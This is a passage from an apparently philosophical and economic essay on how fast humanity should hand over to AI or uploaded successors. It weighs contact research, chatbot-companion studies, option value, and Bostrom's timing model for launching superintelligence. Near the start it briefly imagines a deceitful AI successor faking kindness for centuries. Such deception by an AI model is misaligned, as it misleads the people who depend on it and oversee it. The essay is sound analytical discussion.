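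Love can be real even if its object was designed to attract it. Evolution gave babies round faces that make adults want to look after them, and nobody thinks this makes parental love false. Manufactured affection is more worrying when its makers use it to get consent to something, or when what people love is very different from what they believe it to be. If the robot children really shared their parents' values and would make sacrifices for them, the fact that their charm was designed would be a minor concern.

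Living side by side for a long time could help people find out whether their successors cared about them, but only if a deceitful successor would be too impatient to keep up the pretence. A machine that doesn't age might find it easy to act kindly for the thousand years humanity would take to die out if each couple had one child. People would learn more from how the successors treated those who had become weak and had nothing left to offer, just as we learn something about grown-up children when their parents become frail.

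### What caring requires

People can also get used to their successors without caring about them, and the two may look alike from the outside. In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings argued that a caring relation involves both sides. One person attends to another's needs and is moved to help, and the other recognises this and responds. Hendrycks believes that eigenism makes some of the intuitions behind care ethics precise, but his formula leaves out the response. Under it, two people who ignored each other for thirty years in the same small office could count as highly connected. By Noddings's standard, a machine that gave all the right answers without taking in what the person said would leave the relation incomplete, though the person might never notice.

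Niko Kolodny argued in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that loving someone partly means valuing one's relationship with them for its own sake. This explains why a man would not accept a perfect duplicate of his wife in her place, since he has no history with the duplicate. Kolodny's view supports the claim that care grows out of shared history, but it also limits how far that care extends. A woman who loves the AI that helped raise her has a special reason to want it to do well, but she has no relationship with the ten billion other minds that will inherit the planet and may feel about them roughly as she does about strangers.

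Caring about someone also means wanting her life to go well for her own sake, which is possible only if her life can go well or badly for her. If AIs feel nothing and have no interests, people might love them as sailors love a ship, but couldn't do them any good. Living together for a long time may not show whether AIs have feelings or interests. A system trained on human writing can talk movingly about its feelings whether or not it has any, so even a hundred years of such conversations wouldn't resolve the doubt.

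### Does contact make groups like each other?

Research on prejudice between human groups comes closest to testing whether living side by side leads to goodwill. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice, especially between people of equal status who cooperate towards common goals with authorities' support. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants and found an average improvement of 0.43 standard deviations.

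Only 5 per cent of those studies were experiments. In the others, people with little prejudice may have sought out contact, so it is hard to tell whether contact reduced prejudice. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) looked for experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. It found 27, none of which examined contact between races among people over 25. The average effect was still large, at 0.39 standard deviations, but it almost disappeared in the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance.

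*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using only experiments registered in advance. In 41 experiments with nearly 40,000 participants, contact by itself improved attitudes and behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations, which is like raising the share of people who answer yes to a question from 50 to 54 per cent. Contact improved participants' relations with the people they had met more than their view of the group as a whole.

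That last result is the most serious problem for the overlap argument, because it fits Kolodny's account. People may become very fond of the AIs they know and still not want AIs in general to inherit the Earth. The same could be true of how AIs feel about humans, which matters more if the AIs are stronger.

Half of these experiments involved an hour of contact or less, so they are weak evidence about a shared lifetime. A longer overlap might have a much larger effect, but long coexistence doesn't always prevent war. Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Muslims had lived in the same towns for centuries before the war of 1992, and many in the cities had intermarried. Humans and much more capable AIs also wouldn't meet as equals, which is one of Allport's conditions. Lowe found that experiments meeting all of these conditions did no better overall, although those that varied a single condition generally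 found that it helped.

### Living with chatbots

Millions of people talk to AI systems every day, and some regard them as friends or partners. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. On average, people became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, something else, such as the holidays, could have caused these changes.

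Participants who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked longer. They also averaged only about five minutes a day, which is too little to count as living side by side.

Studies with other comparison groups have had mixed results. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, and less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a study in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI did. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. An AI without that memory can't build a shared history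 with someone, so the study is a weak test of the overlap argument.

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but participants had chosen for themselves to use a companion, and some may have done so because their friendships were already failing.

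Many users report better experiences with AI companions. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults described companions that comforted them through a breakup with a friend or reminded them to take their medicine. One participant said a companion had made it possible to believe they deserved love. Another stopped his medication and therapy after his companion taught him to manage stress, and considered this a success.

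All this research measures how people feel and behave. It can't show whether the AI cares about them, and it doesn't measure whether they want the AI's life to go well for its own sake. It does suggest that attachment forms quickly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot develops after about a week of regular use. If attachment were enough, the ten-year history would leave plenty of time for it to form.

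Deeper bonds take longer to form. Raising a child takes about two decades, and it may take a lifetime to learn whether someone will stand by you in old age. No single relationship can deepen beyond a lifetime, so the overlap argument supports a transition of perhaps fifty to a hundred years. A longer one could still help by letting customs of mutual care develop. In the ten-generation history, love between neighbouring generations comes easily because each generation's successors are its own children, but the first humans never meet the last successors.

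Affection for AIs may also keep people from starting families with each other, in which case the bond that was supposed to make succession acceptable would help cause it.

### The Neanderthals

Modern humans have shared a continent with close relatives before. They spread from Africa into Eurasia between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and Neanderthals died out around 40,000 years ago after several millennia of coexistence, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*. The two groups had children together, and people outside sub-Saharan Africa get about 2 per cent of their ancestry from Neanderthals (range 1 to 4 per cent). *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* puts the share at 2 to 3 per cent and describes early modern humans in Romania and Bulgaria who probably had a Neanderthal ancestor within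 the previous 10 to 20 generations.

The mixing may have been lopsided. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports no sign of recent interbreeding with modern humans in the genomes of ten of the last Neanderthals. Perhaps the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans, at least in that region.

Thousands of years of coexistence with modern humans, and many shared descendants, did not save the Neanderthals as a people. But the case can't show that living together fails to produce care, because nobody knows how the two groups felt about each other. Some of their children may have come from affectionate unions and others from the capture of women.

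The Neanderthals may not have died out through violence. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* shows how small groups of newcomers, arriving repeatedly, could have absorbed a much smaller Neanderthal population. That would make the Neanderthals' end closer to transformation than to replacement. The ten late genomes count against this explanation, because a people being absorbed should carry some of the newcomers' DNA. But ten individuals from one part of Europe can't rule it out.

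In the model, the difference in numbers is enough to make the smaller group disappear, even if nobody wishes it harm. Artificial minds could outnumber humans far more quickly than modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals, because a computer can copy a mind in minutes. Even if those minds were fond of every person they knew, a human population would need its own land and resources to last, and a way to keep them once the artificial minds could easily take them.

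## Does going slowly keep choices open?

If humans disappear and their successors turn out to be miserable, or to feel nothing at all, it may be impossible to bring humans back, just as nobody could bring back the Neanderthals. This gives people who are unsure about a succession a reason to delay it until they know more, even if they think it would probably be good. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

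### What waiting is worth

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. Because people can develop a preserved valley later but can't turn a developed one back into wilderness, preservation is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, provided that they will learn more about the valley in the meantime. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made a similar case. The OECD defines this extra value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for people who don't mind risk.

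Suppose an irreversible change is worth either +100 or −80, with equal chance. Acting now is worth 10 on average. If people wait instead, at a cost of 5, they find out which it is. Half the time they learn that the change is good and gain 100, and otherwise they leave things as they are, so waiting is worth 50 − 5 = 45. It pays as long as it costs less than 40. (For superintelligence, much of the cost would be deaths that an earlier launch might have prevented.)

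This reasoning needs three conditions:

- People can't undo the change. If they could, they might as well try it at once and go back if it went badly.
- Waiting brings information. If people learn nothing, they have paid 5 to face the same gamble.
- The choice is still there afterwards.

The information needn't be perfect. If it is right with probability p, waiting in this example is worth 90p − 45, which is better than acting now when p is above about 0.61. But time alone may not produce information that reliable. If people are waiting to find out whether machines feel anything, a delay helps only if somebody uses it to study consciousness and makes progress.

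### The long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have popularised the idea of a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible on a grand scale, such as spreading to the stars. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* takes this description from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. One reason to want that time is uncertainty about what to aim for. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people are heading for a world of humans and trillions of AI beings, and that "I have no clue what that good society looks like".

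Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked ideal but was in fact dismal. He therefore thinks people should aim for a state in which they have much better judgement, better ways of coordinating globally, and more technology and resources, without having corrupted their values. People in that state would have more options and be better at choosing between them.

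Bostrom's proposal doesn't support going slowly everywhere. He warns that the shortest path may not be the best one, because some technologies could destroy a civilisation that acquires them before it can coordinate. But he thinks that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on uploading would also close an option, although later generations could repeal it more easily than they could recreate an extinct species.

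Stocker doubts that humanity could remove the main dangers before it started reflecting, or keep the reflection going for 10,000 years without harming people. He also suspects that moral philosophy needs real situations to work on and might do badly without them. Other critics fear that people would come to see the pause as the proper state of the world. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could then prolong it forever.

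That last worry is the most damaging because it means the long reflection might fail the third condition. Ten thousand years is more than 300 generations. The people alive at the end would have grown up in a world whose whole purpose was to avoid deciding, and they might be much worse at deciding than those who started the pause.

### Why a better technology can call for more patience

Waiting decades is easier to defend. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have a disastrous flaw. If the flaw exists, it is discovered at an unpredictable date. Some sectors using the technology by then can't switch back and suffer lasting damage.

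Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that the flaw exists, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should switch when this year's extra output is worth more than the expected loss. That loss is the year's risk of disaster multiplied by the chance of getting stuck and by the size of the lasting loss. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and the others follow as μ falls.

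In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using the new technology would get stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the results of their formula with these numbers, for two possible rates of improvement in the new technology.

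| Years without a disaster | Probability that the flaw exists | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year | The same, at 3.8 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 per cent | none | under 1 per cent |
| 20 | 8 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 | 5 per cent | 29 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 | 3 per cent | 78 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent | all | 58 per cent |
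| 60 | 1 per cent | all | all |

The more promising technology starts a little earlier but takes much longer to reach every sector. This follows from the assumption that a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. At the example's discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times its first year's amount if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The gains grow just as fast, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, while getting stuck loses everything that follows. If the damage is smaller than what the sector produces with the new technology, the result reverses, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster.

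The model also assumes that, however few people use the technology, it keeps improving and its flaw appears just as soon. This may make waiting look better than it is because, as Acemoglu and Lensman accept, early use might teach people about misuse.

The model also doesn't support transitions that last for centuries. If the flaw took 200 years on average to appear instead of 20, the formula would have 70 per cent of sectors switching to the slower-improving technology by year 20, instead of 3 per cent, because the danger in any one year is much smaller and the model discounts later losses. Someone who refuses to discount the future, as Ord does, would have to redo the calculation.

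### Slow changes that nobody can reverse

A slow change can be just as irreversible as a fast one. In the ten-generation history from the opening, the last school for children without implants might close in the fourth generation, and the last doctors who know how to treat an unmodified brain might retire in the sixth. Suppose each generation has a one in ten chance of losing something people would need to go back. After ten generations, the chance that people can still go back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Another worry is that none of these losses has to look important at the time.

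A fast change can leave a way back if people plan for one. Suppose that in the ten-year history a million volunteers remain biological, with their own land and a guarantee that the uploads will leave it alone. If they and their descendants averaged three children per woman, there would be eight billion of them after about 670 years. That wouldn't give the uploaded people their bodies back, but humanity could recover from a mistake that would be final in the slower history.

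The option to reverse the change is also useless if nobody will use it. People would probably need it most if the beings in charge were cruel or indifferent, and such beings would have little reason to give up power.

### What can happen during the wait

Waiting may also let somebody else decide. Suppose that in the first example a rival has probability q of making a rushed version of the change while everyone else waits, and that this version is certain to be worth −80. Waiting is then worth 45 − 130q, so it is better than acting at once only if q is below about 27 per cent. A person can accept Arrow and Fisher's results and still want to hurry if she thinks that the race has started and that her side's version would be safer. A war during the delay could also close the choice.

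Entrenched power is a slower danger. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, the first five add up to 310 years, longer than the ten-generation history, although at the start the leaders could be fairly sure of only ten.

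This poses a difficulty for the long reflection, which MacAskill helped to popularise. A government that could stop everyone on Earth from building artificial minds for centuries would be unusually likely to keep its power. Whether it would let people choose freely depends on who runs it, and MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic.

He also gives reasons why future rulers may last longer than past ones. Dictators have always died, and children have never inherited their parents' values exactly. Uploaded rulers wouldn't die of old age, and people who design their successors could choose what those successors want. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

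Some transitions carry these dangers as much as delay does. In the ten-year history, whoever holds power at the end could still hold it a thousand years later. In the ten-generation history, rulers remain mortal for longer, so death continues to limit how long they can hold power. That is an advantage unless parents start to choose their children's loyalties along with their implants.

### Learning can also favour boldness

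Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds most reliably when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to flood a valley. The speed of a transition is a matter of degree, and the economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that for choices of this kind, the prospect of learning more is not always a reason for caution.

Suppose two mountain villages share 12 loads of firewood. Next winter will be harsh in one village, which will need 6 loads, and mild in the other, which will need 2, but nobody knows yet which will be which. If the road between them closes before anyone finds out, each village has to store 6 loads, and there is nothing to burn this year. If a forecast will arrive before the road closes, the villages need to store only 8 loads between them and can burn the other 4 now. Burning wood is irreversible, but the prospect of learning more makes it sensible to burn more of it now.

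A society in transition could be in a similar position. If it has no idea which human skills and institutions it will need again, it has to preserve all of them, but it can let some go sooner if it expects to find out in time.

It isn't clear how often this happens. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. The argument still looks sound for a complete replacement of humanity, which is close to all or nothing. It is weaker as an argument for spreading the replacement over many years.

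### Duration or stopping points?

Suppose the change from the first example happens in ten equal, irreversible steps, each worth +10 if the change is good and −8 if it is bad. People learn which it is 20 years after the first step, perhaps because an upload's mind takes that long to deteriorate. In the first four schedules below, people can stop after any step.

| Schedule | Year of the last step, if the change is good | Steps taken if the change is bad | Average value |
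|---|---|---|---|
| One step a year | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One step every 5 years | 45 | 4 | 34 |
| One step every 25 years | 225 | 1 | 46 |
| One step, a pause until year 20, then one step a year | 28 | 1 | 46 |
| One step every 25 years, with no way to stop | 225 | 10 | 10 |

A single pause after a small first step protects people as well as 225 years of slow steps does, while the slow schedule protects them no better than the fastest one if there is no way to stop. The table leaves out the losses from delay, which would favor the pause even more. The protection therefore comes from being able to stop. Going slowly helps only by giving evidence time to arrive before the next step, and it adds no option value after that.

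Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, support this with a more general model, in which people learn both by using a technology and by letting time pass. As in the table, people can stop scaling the technology up but can't scale it back down. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how far a firm may go in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Among all the policies they consider, this gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even if the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. A firm that goes slower than the cap doesn't weaken this guarantee, since it holds back only when it gains from waiting. Because the regulator can raise the cap quickly after good news, a "speed limit" of this kind could permit a fast transition.

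Regulators also have to be willing to slow or halt the transition when the time comes. A government may promise today to halt uploading in 20 years if the first uploads fare badly, but by then half its voters could be uploads. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, under their assumptions, the adaptive cap is the only policy among those with this guarantee that a regulator would never have a clear reason to replace later. But they assume that the regulator's aims stay the same, and a transition that changes the voters may also change those aims.

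The obvious way to improve the ten-year history is to let a few thousand volunteers upload first while everyone else waits two or three decades to see how they fare. The transition would then take perhaps 30 or 40 years. In the ten-generation history, every birth is in principle a chance to stop, because parents can refuse the implant, but competition for jobs would make refusing impractical for most of them. Keeping that choice open would require money for families who refuse, and schools and doctors still able to teach and treat children without implants.

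## Who dies or suffers while the transition is delayed?

If a few thousand volunteers upload first and everyone else waits 25 years to see how they fare, many of those who wait will die before they find out. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), which is about 62 million a year, or more than 1.5 billion over the 25 years. Advanced medicine or uploading might save some of them, and anyone who prefers a slower transition has to explain why those people should go without these technologies.

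The harm that delay does to people now alive eventually stops growing. After about 120 years, all eight billion of them will have died without receiving whatever the transition could have given them, so on a strict person-affecting view, a delay of 500 years is no worse than a delay of 120.

### Bostrom's dragon

Bostrom made an earlier version of this argument in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), in which a dragon representing ageing demands thousands of human lives every day. Over the centuries people get so used to this that they build a railway to deliver the victims, and learned men teach that accepting the dragon is part of being human. When engineers work out how to build a missile that could kill it, the authorities take a long time to agree. The missile works, but the king regrets that his people didn't start years earlier, when they could have saved millions of lives.

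The fable is a good reply to people who defend death just by calling it natural. But the king's choice is easy because his missile can't kill everyone in the kingdom. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom therefore asks how much risk is worth taking, counting only the interests of people alive today.

### What odds should a patient accept?

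Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that everyone dies at once if the launch goes badly, and that if it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

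Launching now, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that everyone dies. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

For the general formula, let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before the launch and m₁ the risk after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so the rest of a life is worth q₀/m₀ without superintelligence and q₁/m₁ with it. Launching is better if

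x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

The 97 per cent threshold comes mostly from assuming that a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years of life. If it gave them 60 more years, instead of the 40 they would have without it, the threshold would be only 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. The threshold also depends on treating the choice as now or never. Few people want to wait for ever, and the answer changes a great deal if people can wait ten years instead.

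### How long to wait

Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that 2.5 per cent of people die each year from other causes, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The table shows the prospects of an average person alive today.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until the launch | Chance of living until the launch and surviving it |
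|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 30 per cent | 88 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 9 | 19 per cent | 80 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 20 | 6 per cent | 60 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 50 | 0.3 per cent | 28 per cent | 28 per cent |

Waiting another year improves people's average chance of surviving as long as the risk from the launch is above about 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, a year of research raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of one in 40, but one person in 40 dies during that year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes about nine years of research to bring it down to about 20 per cent.

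Bostrom's own formula lets risk and deaths change continuously, and also counts the years people live while they wait. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which it falls (0.105 for a tenth a year). In this example the formula gives 9.4 years, and waiting stops paying at a risk of 18.6 per cent.

So even someone who cares only about people alive today should oppose launching at 50 per cent here, because waiting nine years would raise the expected number of survivors by about 1.1 billion out of eight billion people. But they should also oppose waiting 20 years, which would lose about 600 million of those additional expected survivors.

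The next table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is now 20 per cent | If it is now 50 per cent | If it is now 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | none | none | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
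| 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years where this table has 31, which seems to be a slip, because Bostrom's formula gives 31.)

The wait is shorter when the risk falls very quickly, because the danger soon passes, and when it falls very slowly, because waiting adds so little safety. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should immediately accept a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies. All the waits in the table are far shorter than a century.

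In this model, people born later will choose the same moment to launch as people alive now, because the threshold depends on death rates and the speed of research. The launch therefore won't be postponed forever, even if each new generation redoes the calculation.

### Discounting and caution

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life starting now. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. With the same discounting, the threshold rises to 72 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good.

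Most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom accounts for this by counting extra years for less the more years a person already has, at a rate taken from health economics. Doubling a person's remaining life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so they would need a 60 per cent chance of winning to accept the bet.

The table shows how these changes affect the best wait when the initial risk is 50 per cent. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

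| Assumption added | Risk falls by 10 per cent a year | Risk falls by 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | none |
| People discount the future by 3 per cent a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | none |
| Extra years count for less | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The optimal delay stays between about 7 and 11 years if safety research makes good progress, but ranges from zero to 29 years if progress is slow, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, which seems wise.

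### People who have less time

People of different ages should want different launch dates. In the example without discounting, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, an 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year does best if the launch comes within about four months. A 25-year-old in a rich country does best if it comes in roughly 25 years, when the risk is below 4 per cent and her own chance of dying has begun to climb.

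Bostrom argues that anyone who gives priority to the worse off should favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and many of them can't wait for better odds. He considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, so people should wait much longer.

He rejects it because he thinks it confuses old age with the illnesses that usually come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

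### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's results suggest that developers should move quickly to the point where they could launch a superintelligence, and then be ready to pause briefly before they launch it. He expects researchers to make much faster progress once they have the actual system to study. In his examples, the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year before that point. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for three or four months and 25 per cent for the following year, after which progress slows again.

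In one scenario, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and developers can hurry as much as they like, the best plan is to skip 20 years of preparation, pause for 16 months, and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. Those 16 months cut the risk by nearly half, which would take about 13 years at the earlier rate of 5 per cent a year.

The plan depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet seen, and on developers stopping just when they have the most to gain from continuing. If the burst doesn't come, developers can't recover the years of preparation they skipped. Tests during the pause would add option value, because developers could launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing.

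Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire. Research may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer chips may keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent. The people who decide when to end it may tend not to be very old or very sick, and each new group could find its own reasons to wait a little longer.

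### Objections to the surgery argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the argument reckless. His first objection is that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom had put at the centre of "Astronomical Waste". In the online discussion of the new paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is right on its own. He sees it as one possible part of a more complicated view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

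That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the results change quickly when other considerations are included. In the example where the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent, suppose people had a modest concern for later generations and would give up a tenth of their own chance of a very long life for them. They could then wait 18 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 7.5 per cent.

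Another objection is that an average leaves out too much about who gains and who loses. In the simplest model, a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each is just as good as one with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Yet almost everybody would call the first launch monstrous. Bostrom answered that the threshold shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting a technology advance. Both points seem right, but they make the 97 per cent figure much less useful as a guide to action.

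The benefits could be just as uneven. If the new medicine reached only half of humanity, the threshold would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent, because the half who received it would pull up the average. For people who would never get the medicine, any risk would be a pure loss. The poor have a reason to hurry only if someone makes sure that they benefit too.

People also care about more than their own life-years. Häggström guesses that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a launch would need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This omission is especially awkward given the surgery comparison, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds are excellent, and in a launch a few people would expose eight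 billion to the risk.

Bostrom expects the wishes that come from people's love for their families to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. That may be true within families, but it is much harder to see what would cancel a wish for humanity to continue, or for a world that one can still understand.

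Häggström also complains that Bostrom can make a bold case for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom does state the restriction in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But a busy politician is more likely to remember the surgery analogy than the subtitle.

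Finally, nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing, or how many years that would take. Other research might also stop it. If a woman has an even chance of living to see the same cures without superintelligence, never launching gives her 720 expected years instead of 40, and the threshold falls from 97 to 49 per cent. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify much longer waits, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

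### Suffering on both sides

Each year of delay is also another year of dementia, chronic pain and hunger for people who might have escaped them. Delay may harm animals too. Humans slaughter tens of billions of farmed animals every year, many after miserable lives, and uploaded people would not need meat. This farming could end nearly three centuries sooner in the ten-year history from the opening than in the ten-generation one.

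Haste could also create new suffering. Bostrom sets aside digital minds with moral status, and the worst outcome in his models is everyone's death. But developers in a hurry might build digital minds that suffer and copy them by the billion without noticing their suffering. They might also give a few people complete control over everyone else, including people who can no longer die of old age.

If everyone who dies in a year of delay would otherwise have lived for another 1,400 years, that delay means losing about 87 billion years of life. Suppose also that finishing a year earlier adds one percentage point to the chance that ten billion digital minds live in misery for 1,000 years. That adds an expected 100 billion years of misery. These figures are invented, and the estimate of misery could easily be a thousand times too high or too low, so nobody can tell at present which harm is larger.

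A strict person-affecting view ignores these digital minds, which is hard to accept if they would be miserable. Many defenders of such views hold instead that we have no reason to create happy beings but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. On that version, the prospect of creating digital minds can only be a reason for caution.

If some AIs already have feelings and people use them as tools, a slow transition could keep them in servitude for a century before anyone grants them rights. Waiting helps these AIs only if researchers use the time to learn what makes a mind suffer.

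### Cures without successors

In Bostrom's models, people survive a successful launch, rather than being replaced, and live for 1,400 years on average. So even if his argument is sound, it supports early cures rather than early succession. If medicine can stop ageing while humans remain in charge of the world, the 62 million deaths a year are a reason to speed up medicine, but not a reason for successors to take over sooner.

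Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI as would die in nine and a half years at today's death rate, since the full rate would apply for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent, cutting the death rate to a tenth would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 to 32 years and reduce the risk at launch from 19 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

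People who want a slow transition therefore have a strong reason to support research on ageing. Even if that research succeeds, some people will still be impatient for whatever else superintelligence offers. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, which discounts the future and assumes life improves after superintelligence is launched, cutting the death rate enough to raise life expectancy to 1,400 years lengthens the best pause only from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

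It may also be hard to get the cures first. They might require AI that is already dangerous, and Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then have to reach billions of people. Still, an AI that designs drugs under human control is very different from one that replaces humanity.

Medicine is hardest to separate from transformation if uploading turns out to be the only cure, because uploading is itself a transformation. Even then, people wouldn't all have to upload at the same time. Dying people could upload if they wished, while healthy people stayed as they were and went on having biological children. The transition would start early and last for centuries without anyone having to die to keep it slow.

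The dying would also be sensible first volunteers, because they have the least to lose if the procedure fails. Doctors already give some terminally ill patients drugs that regulators have not yet approved. If uploading preserves people, letting the dying upload in the ten-generation history would prevent most of its deaths from old age without shortening the transition.

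## Does gradual change lead people to accept what they would otherwise refuse?

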